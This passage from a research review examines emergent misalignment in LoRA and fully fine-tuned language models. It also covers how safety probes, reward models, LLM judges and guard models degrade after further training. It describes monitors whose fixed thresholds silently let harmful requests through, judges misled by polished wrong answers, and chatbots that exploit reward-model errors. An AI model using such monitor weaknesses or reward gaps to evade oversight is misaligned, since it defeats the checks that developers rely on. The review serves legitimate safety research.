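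These results suggest that LoRA used the persona, but they don't show that limited capacity was the reason. *LoRA Without Regret* offers a rough way to check. Neural networks can store about 2 bits per trained parameter, and memorizing text takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-one adapter for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, so it could store about 6 million bits, or 1,000 tokens for each of 6,000 examples. A rank-one adapter for a 32-billion-parameter model is larger, so it should have had enough capacity for this dataset unless the coding answers were very long.

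The estimate applies to very long training, so it doesn't rule out a looser version of the explanation, in which a narrow solution fits in a rank-one update but is harder to find during training. The results across ranks support this only weakly. If higher ranks learned the narrow task better, the rate of insecure code should have risen with rank, but the rates were 1.4%, 3.2%, 1.4% and 5.4%.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, using LoRA with different learning-rate schedules. To find solutions that spread less misbehavior, they searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior on unrelated questions than the other. The differences they found were small and shrank as they added test questions. In most of their other experiments, misalignment grew as training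 loss fell. Changing the schedule evidently isn't enough to stop misbehavior from spreading, but they used only LoRA, so the result doesn't show whether full fine-tuning would do better.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues call the strong new directions that LoRA adds to a weight matrix intruder dimensions. They count a direction y from the singular value decomposition of the trained matrix as an intruder if it resembles none of the original matrix's directions x₁, x₂ and so on:

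largest cosine between y and any xᵢ < ε

The researcher chooses the threshold ε. A direction can have a cosine below ε with every original direction even though the original directions together span the whole space. For example, an equal mixture of 4,096 perpendicular directions has a cosine of 1/64, or about 0.016, with each of them.

Shuttleworth and colleagues checked the ten strongest directions of every matrix in their main count of intruder dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while full fine-tuning almost never did. A model they examined at rank 2,048 had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one. Intruder dimensions grew stronger as training continued.

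These directions affect what the model forgets. When Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened them after training, the model became much better at predicting its original training text and lost little accuracy on the new task. LoRA still usually forgot less overall than full fine-tuning. But two LoRA models with nearly the same accuracy on the new task could generalize quite differently, depending on the scaling factor α and the learning rate.

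The misaligned persona may not be an intruder dimension, although both are prominent at low rank. The ranks don't match very well, since misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B had nearly disappeared by rank 64, whereas intruder dimensions were still present at rank 256 in Llama 2. They also differ in kind, because an intruder dimension is new to a weight matrix, while the persona is a direction that the model's hidden states already contained. A direct test would be to weaken the intruder dimensions in the rank-one model and see whether it gives fewer misaligned answers.

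The Thinking Machines study also helps distinguish learning a task from picking up side effects. In that study, LoRA matched full fine-tuning as long as the adapter had enough capacity and covered the MLP matrices. Adding the attention matrices didn't help further. In reinforcement learning, where the model gets roughly one bit of information from each attempt, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning.

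Drake and Eberstadt's adapters covered all the linear layers and trained on a small dataset, so by these criteria they should have learned the coding task about as well as full fine-tuning. But the study measured training loss and task rewards, so it doesn't show whether methods that learn a task equally well will also behave alike on unrelated questions.

### Smaller models and bad medical advice

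The low-rank peak did not appear in the smaller 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of the same model, where misaligned answers stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. This fits poorly with the idea of limited room, because a rank-one update to a smaller model contains fewer numbers and should leave even less room for a narrow solution. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the persona is not a useful shortcut for insecure code in the 7B model. The loss slope was +0.024 in that model and −0.52 in the 32B model, though their hidden states differ too much for an exact comparison.

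Full fine-tuning also caused broad misalignment when the data changed, so a large update does not always keep misbehavior narrow. After training on bad medical advice, about 22% of the 32B model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1% after training on good medical advice. The 7B model's rate after bad advice was about 24%.

To account for this, Drake and Eberstadt add a second variable, the distance between the training task and broad misalignment. They think insecure code is far from misalignment, so a model trained on it becomes misaligned only when a small update forces a shortcut. They also think bad medical advice is close enough that ordinary learning leads to misalignment even with a full update. But they have no good measure of this distance. Their geometric measure barely separated medical advice from code. How openly harmful the data looked didn't predict the result either,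 as the table for full fine-tuning shows.

| Training data | Rated openness of harm | Persona slope after training | Misaligned answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 0.150 | 21.7 |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 0.130 | 13.9 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 0.106 | 6.4 |

Ranking the four datasets by the size of the persona slope put them in the right order, but a random ranking would do so one time in 24. The researchers measured the slope after training, so it describes a misaligned model more than it predicts which dataset will produce one.

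Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, suggest a simpler reason for the gap between code and advice. They crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) and fine-tuned models on one combination at a time. Misalignment usually spread most to questions involving the same task, and changing the topic made less difference. The open-ended conversational questions used to test for misalignment are much closer to requests for advice than to requests for code, so models trained on medical advice may score higher partly because the test resembles their training. This doesn't explain why LoRA and full fine-tuning differed on the same insecure code.

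The medical experiments also show that blocking the persona can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 7B model on bad medical advice while pushing its hidden states away from the persona. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, whereas pushing in random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%. Training probably strengthened the persona to compensate for the push. A developer using this kind of defense would need to know in advance which type of data was causing the problem.

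The exception for insecure code may not extend to other models. Drake and Eberstadt point out that OpenAI researchers had already misaligned GPT-4o with full fine-tuning on insecure code. The pattern was different again in Drake and Eberstadt's own runs on Gemma 2 27B, where training roughly doubled the share of insecure code, from about 10% to 21%, but misaligned answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

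### Other models in which misalignment rises with rank

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found the opposite relationship between rank and misalignment. They trained four models on sycophantic answers, insecure code and bad medical advice, with 1,000 examples per run. The table shows the percentage of answers that were misaligned, excluding code, refusals and incoherent text.

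| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 27 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 37 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 10 | 23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 19 | 25 |

Full fine-tuning on two other datasets, one of risky financial advice and one of subtly wrong professional advice, gave average misalignment rates of 20% to 34%. On the professional advice, Qwen's rate was 12% to 18% with rank-16 LoRA and 28% to 34% with full fine-tuning, so the smaller update limited the misalignment in this case.

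The choice of modules may explain part of the conflict. Nghiem and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices, and Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters learn less well. In Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-4 adapter on those two matrices has about 1.7 million parameters, fewer than a rank-one adapter on all seven matrices in each layer. The low-rank models may have learned less of the harmful data, which would fit Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' finding that misalignment grows as training loss falls. But these very small adapters produced the least misalignment, when they should have produced the most if limited capacity pushed models toward the persona.

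The rank sweep has only one run for each model, dataset and rank, and it combines insecure code with openly harmful text, so it doesn't refute Drake and Eberstadt's result for insecure code at 32B. But its results make it unwise to recommend high ranks or full fine-tuning as a general protection against emergent misalignment.

Nghiem and colleagues also disagree with Drake and Eberstadt about whether full fine-tuning and LoRA move a model in the same direction. They measured how training moved the hidden states along seven traits, including harmlessness, honesty and power-seeking. On the two harmful datasets, both methods moved the models in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.91. This is weak evidence that the methods work through the same mechanism, because seven traits capture only a small part of a hidden state, and harmless math training also moved Llama and Gemma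 in almost that direction, though less far.

A fairer test of rank would train one model on both insecure code and bad medical advice, at several ranks and with full fine-tuning. It would keep the adapters on the same modules throughout and tune the learning rate separately for each method. Comparing the runs at equal training loss would show whether rank affects the spread of misbehavior or mainly how much of the data the model learns.

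### How easily further training reverses it

Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. They used a single rank-one adapter in some runs and rank-32 adapters across the model in others. At first, the misaligned model seemed to recover after only about 40 safe examples, and in the rank-one runs it then seemed to stay aligned through the second round of risky advice. This would have meant a brief correction gave lasting protection.

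The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a corrected model could become misaligned again. The earlier result had depended heavily on this superficial difference. Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden rotation in the adapter's weights that earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the change in behavior and didn't recur in later phases.

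They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than researchers had thought. Their experiments cast more doubt on the claims about recovery and internal signatures than on emergent misalignment itself, since fine-tuning on risky advice did make their models broadly misaligned.

Askin and colleagues report more encouraging results on reversal. They took models misaligned by one kind of bad data and trained them on good answers from a single combination of topic and task. Most combinations reduced misalignment to nearly zero on a broad set of 240 questions, even when the good and bad data covered different tasks. A developer may therefore be able to repair a model without knowing what caused the problem. To test how durable the repair is, researchers could repeat the experiment with good and bad answers of equal length, then train on the bad data again. All of these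 adapters used LoRA, so we don't yet know whether misalignment from full fine-tuning is harder to reverse.

### Whether different fine-tunes share components

If different kinds of bad data changed the same small part of a model, developers could monitor or repair that part. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared attention heads in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B that they had fine-tuned with rank-32 LoRA on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice.

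For each version, the researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the hidden state at layer 23 toward misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three versions, which would almost never happen if the rankings were unrelated.

They then did the reverse, replacing the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The random sets contained the same number of heads from the same layers.

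| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The selected heads clearly contribute to the behavior, especially after financial and sports training. But the test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, and some misalignment remained in every version. The rankings may also agree more than they should, because Haseeb and Tahir estimated all three misalignment directions from the same answers, which the medical version generated.

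Drake and Eberstadt found much less similarity when they compared the persona directions themselves in Qwen2.5-32B. They adjusted the cosines to give less weight to directions in which all hidden states vary a lot. The adjusted cosine was 0.27 between insecure code and medical advice, and 0.03 to 0.12 between the other pairs of datasets. Directions from repeated training on the same insecure code had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the low values. The adjustment made a large difference, lowering the cosine between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04.

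The two findings can both be right, since the same attention heads can write different directions into the hidden state. Deleting the persona direction found in insecure-code training also failed to reduce misalignment in the medical model, so a repair that targets one direction may not work on models trained on other data. The shared heads that Haseeb and Tahir found might be a better target, but their study examined only LoRA at one rank. Tracing the same heads after full fine-tuning would show whether it produces misalignment through the same parts of the model as LoRA.

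## Judges, reward models and probes built on a fine-tuned network

Developers also train language models to judge text. Llama Guard, which scored many of the experiments described so far, classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Some evaluators pick the better of two answers, and others monitor a chatbot's hidden states and stop it partway through a harmful reply. An evaluator's errors can spread because developers use its scores to filter other models' answers and to train new models. Later training can damage an evaluator's ability to judge, just as it can damage refusal, and an evaluator may also fail on text unlike its training data.

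### Three builds

The cheapest evaluator is a linear probe on a frozen network. It turns the hidden state h into a score:

score = w · h + b

For Llama 3 8B, training the probe sets only 4,097 numbers, the 4,096 coefficients in w and the constant b. A developer can attach the probe to the chatbot it monitors, which adds very little computation. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed re-inserting the assistant's opening marker into a half-written answer, measured about 25 milliseconds for a probe check at that marker. A separate guard model of similar size took nearly 500 milliseconds to check a 10,000-token answer. The drawback is that fine-tuning the chatbot changes h, the activations the probe reads, but leaves w and b unchanged. People who run the model themselves can also leave the probe out.

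Training a judge with LoRA adds an adapter to the original model, and often a small output layer that produces the score. The same weights can serve as a chatbot with the adapter off and as a judge with it on. Anyone who has the files can remove the adapter and recover the original model. If the developer later fine-tunes the shared weights, the adapter receives hidden states that differ from those it was trained on, as a probe would.

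Full fine-tuning produces a separate judge with no detachable part. Fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't affect the judge, but the judge needs as much memory as another whole model. An operator can still remove it from the system, and further training can change it. Text that gets a good score for the wrong reasons can bypass all three kinds of evaluator.

Reward models, which score answers so that other models can learn from the scores, usually train on pairs of answers to the same prompt. If r is the score, the loss for one pair is

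loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(other answer) )

Scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of about 0.31, as do scores of 12 and 11, because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Shifting all scores by the same amount therefore doesn't affect how a reward model ranks answers, but it can change the output of a detector with a fixed threshold.

### Scores that moved past a fixed threshold

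The harm probes that Lee and colleagues trained on intact models still ranked prompts well after harmful fine-tuning, but in about two thirds of the 72 tests their original thresholds did little better than guessing. They trained each probe on the last-token hidden states of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The tests covered four depths in each model and three training runs.

The ranking usually reflected more than vocabulary. A classifier based only on which words a prompt contained reached an AUROC of about 0.84, and the probes beat it in 67 of the tests.

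Suppose a probe calls a prompt harmful if its score is above 0, and fine-tuning lowers every score by 4. The probe still ranks prompts in the same order, but the threshold of 0 is now too high, so prompts that used to score between 0 and 4 are no longer called harmful.

| | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | AUROC | Accuracy at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −3, −2, −1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 100% |
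| After fine-tuning | −7, −6, −5 | −3, −2, −1 | 1 | 50% |

Every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one. A threshold of −4 would separate them perfectly, but at the old threshold the probe classifies every prompt as harmless.

The real scores often seem to have moved in this direction. In a follow-up test with twice as many harmful prompts as harmless ones, several probes had an accuracy of 0.33 or 0.34, about what a detector would get by calling every prompt harmless. A monitor like this would let harmful requests through with no sign that it was failing. Across the 72 tests, accuracy was lower where the scores had moved further, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

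The obvious repair is to move the probe's threshold. Lee and colleagues set it using only harmless prompts, so that 5% of a sample of 100 scored above it. Accuracy then ranged from 0.45 to 0.97 across the four models they tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new threshold was better in eight of twelve cases and worse in four. On a Llama model fine-tuned on harmless data, it made the probe slightly worse at every depth.

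The AUROC figures are probably somewhat too high. Lee and colleagues tested each probe on the same 400 prompts it was trained on, although with hidden states from the damaged model, and a probe with thousands of coefficients can partly memorize 400 prompts. When they repeated the test on Llama with new prompts, the AUROC was between 0.824 and 0.942, while the word-based classifier reached 0.813. Moving the threshold raised the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts from 0.602 to 0.713, which is still poor for a safety monitor.

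Little of the surviving signal also seems to come from safety training. Probes trained on three base models with no safety training reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for probes trained on their chat versions. A probe that still works after an attack is therefore weak evidence that the safety training survived. The signal's origin matters less for building a monitor, and a distinction learned in pretraining may even be harder to erase with a hundred examples.

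### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Probes can also help distinguish a model that no longer recognizes harmful requests from one that recognizes them and complies anyway. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, looked for this difference in Qwen2.5 models after harmless reasoning training. They used LoRA on all seven matrices to train the models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. After training, the 3-billion-weight model fulfilled 20.3% of 300 harmful requests, up from 10.0%, and the 7-billion-weight model fulfilled 25.3%, up from 13.3%.

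They then trained two kinds of probe at every layer, separately for the original and fine-tuned models:

- A harm probe distinguished the harmful requests from harmless instructions. Its accuracy stayed at about 0.98.
- A decision probe predicted which of the harmful requests the model would refuse. After the reasoning training, it did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome.

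Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still encoded that a request was harmful, but that this information no longer affected their behavior. The conclusion may be right, but neither probe supports it very strongly.

The harm probe had an easy task because its harmful requests came from HEx-PHI and its harmless ones from Alpaca, which differ greatly in vocabulary. Lee and colleagues found that words alone separated a similar pair, AdvBench and Alpaca, with an AUROC of 0.992, so they drew both kinds of prompt from one dataset. Training a new probe on the fine-tuned model also doesn't show whether the old one would still have worked.

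Even before the reasoning training, the decision probe had little room to improve on guessing. The original 3B model refused 274 of the 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" was right about 91% of the time. At the first layer where the probe beat guessing, it scored 0.923 against 0.917, a difference of about two requests. AUROC would have been a better measure here, since a probe can't score well on it by always guessing the common outcome.

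Training may also have moved the models' decision to a later point. The original models never wrote out extended reasoning before answering these requests, but after training the 3B model did so 46% of the time and the 7B model 60%. About 40% of the answers with extended reasoning were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of the others. If the decision now happens partway through the reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt would miss it.

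The written reasoning is better evidence that the models recognized harm. In 67% of the harmful answers that included reasoning, a concern about safety or ethics appeared there before the model complied. These findings apply to only two models. In the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, reasoning training did not increase harmful answers, and the decision probe's best accuracy rose from 0.95 to 0.97. Harmful answers also did not increase in the Gemma and Ministral models tested.

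### A probe on the answer instead of the request

Zhang and colleagues' probe lasted much better. It uses the hidden state at the re-inserted marker, so it judges the answer written so far as well as the request. They trained it on about 600,000 hidden states from harmful and harmless conversations, then fine-tuned the chatbot with LoRA, apparently without retraining the probe.

After 1,000 updates on Alpaca's harmless instructions, the probe still stopped more than 99% of the Gemma 2 model's answers that began with 100 harmful tokens. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, it stopped about 90% on Gemma 2 and nearly all on Llama 2.

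Several differences could explain why this probe held up when the prompt probes did not. A hundred tokens of harmful text are much easier to recognize than a request alone, and Zhang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate at the marker as the answer grew. They also trained the probe on far more data. They fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate Lee and colleagues used, so the hidden states may have changed less. Running both probes on the same fine-tuned models would help distinguish between these explanations.

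The high stopping rates are also hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate after the same fine-tuning. If fine-tuning had raised the probe's scores on all text, the probe would stop nearly every harmful answer but also many harmless ones. On the original Gemma model, the probe wrongly stopped only 0.4% of answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but that was before the extra fine-tuning, when the threshold still suited the scores.

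### Why changing the features can hurt on unfamiliar data

An evaluator must judge text its developers did not foresee, so its accuracy on new kinds of data matters at least as much as its accuracy on familiar kinds. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only a linear output layer on frozen features. Full fine-tuning did better on data like the training set but could do worse on very different data.

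A tiny network shows why. It has two inputs and computes

score = v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

Here b₁ and b₂ stand for the pretrained features and v for the new output layer. Suppose the correct score is 2(x₁ + x₂) and pretraining has already set b₁ and b₂ to 1, which is ideal. The only training example is the input (1, 0), with a correct score of 2.

Training v alone gives v = 2, which is also right for the unseen input (0, 1). Training all three numbers together in small steps, with v starting at zero, instead ends near v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.6, which gives the training example its correct score of 2. But b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ was zero in training, so the input (0, 1) scores 1.25 instead of 2. The output layer adapted to the change in the first feature, but the second feature did not change with it.

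Training v first avoids the problem in this example, since the error is then zero and further training changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues found that training the output layer first and then the whole network gave better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Their experiments used image models, so the result may not hold for language models that judge text.

### Reward models on frozen and adapted networks

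Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested the idea on reward models built from Gemma 2B. One version kept the network frozen and trained only a small output network. Another used LoRA at rank 32. A third also used LoRA but kept the model's original text output layer and trained on a combined loss:

loss = (1 − α) × reward loss + α × text loss

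The text loss trains the network to keep writing the preferred answers, which limits how far its hidden states can drift. With α at 0.01, its weight is small.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred answer higher. HHH-Alignment tests judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human preferences between chatbot answers. Neither closely resembles the training data.

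| Test | Training pairs | Frozen network | LoRA | LoRA with text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 8,000 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| Familiar data | 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| Familiar data | 400,000 | 63.8 | 72.1 | 73.2 |
| HHH-Alignment | 8,000 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 71.9 |
| HHH-Alignment | 40,000 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 78.7 |
| HHH-Alignment | 400,000 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| MT-Bench | 8,000 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 69.8 |
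| MT-Bench | 40,000 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| MT-Bench | 400,000 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

The frozen network clearly beat ordinary LoRA only on HHH-Alignment with 8,000 training pairs. With more data, LoRA was better on every test, while the frozen network hardly improved. Freezing therefore seems useful mainly when data is scarce, and even then the text loss worked better.

The model with the text loss also had a larger output network than the ordinary LoRA model, which might account for some of its advantage. But Yang and colleagues tried the text loss with a plain linear output layer on Mistral 7B too. After 40,000 training pairs, that version averaged 78.3% on RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, compared with 68.2% for ordinary LoRA.

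Training a model to maximize a reward model's score favors answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, even when there is no attacker. Yang and colleagues measured this by treating a separate reward model as the true standard. When they trained a chatbot by reinforcement learning against the ordinary reward models, the scores it was trained on kept rising, but its scores from the separate model soon began to fall. When the reward models had been trained with the text loss, both scores rose together. The separate model was itself a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights, so this test can't detect mistakes that it shares with the reward model being tested.

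One fully fine-tuned reward model, based on Llama 3 8B and trained with the text loss, scored 87.0% on RewardBench, against 84.7% for an earlier model with the same starting weights and training data but no text loss. Since the LoRA models had different starting weights and data, the results don't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning produces a reward model that generalizes better.

### Judges tied to one kind of evaluation

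Some judges write a verdict in words instead of producing a score from a special output layer. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examined four such judges, which other teams had fine-tuned from early Llama-type models with 7 or 13 billion weights. The judges did well on the test sets released with them but much worse elsewhere.

The judge Prometheus, for example, was trained to grade one answer at a time. On its own test set, its grades had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference grades, higher than GPT-4's 0.74. When it had to pick the better of two answers from another judge's test set, it was right only 24.6% of the time, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. Letting it grade the two answers separately and comparing the grades raised its accuracy to 54.2%, so much of the failure came from the unfamiliar format.

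The judges were also easy to mislead with a polished but wrong answer. On four sets of answer pairs in which the wrong answer looked better, for instance because it was longer or more fluent, they picked the correct answer 17% to 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 picked it 64% to 77% of the time.

Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turned the judges into classifiers for a single task. Consistent with this, two of the judges performed about the same whether or not the prompt told them to judge a particular quality, such as factual accuracy. Measuring how much ability fine-tuning took away would require comparing each judge with the model it was built from. The gap between the judges and GPT-4 doesn't measure this, because GPT-4 is a far stronger model to begin with.

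### Guard models after further training

A company may want to adapt a safety classifier to its own field, such as medicine or law. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, warn that fine-tuning the classifier on even harmless data can destroy its ability to detect harm. They fine-tuned three guard models, which screen text for other models, on 2,000 Alpaca examples using LoRA at rank 8, gave each model 20 harmful prompts, and counted refusal phrases.

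| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| WildGuard 7B | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Counting refusals is a poor way to test a guard model, whose job is to label text. The original Llama Guard neither refused nor complied with 90% of the prompts, perhaps because it was correctly labeling them unsafe. In a second test, the share of harmful outputs from WildGuard rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, but this too measures how it responds to requests rather than how well it classifies them. Alpaca is also an instruction-following dataset, whereas a company adapting a classifier would more likely train it on labeled examples from its field.

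The collapse of Granite Guardian is also suspicious because the distance between its average hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00 after fine-tuning. Base models with no safety training separate such prompts easily, so a fault in the training run or the measurement seems at least as likely as a real loss of the distinction. Hossain and colleagues got 15 of 20 refusals when they penalized movement along safety-related directions during training, which suggests that the ordinary run was unusually destructive, whatever the cause.

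Their adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices in every run. None of these studies of judges, reward models and guard models varied which modules an adapter covered while keeping everything else the same, so it is unknown whether training only a judge's MLP matrices, or only a few of its layers, would make its judgments more durable or help them generalize.
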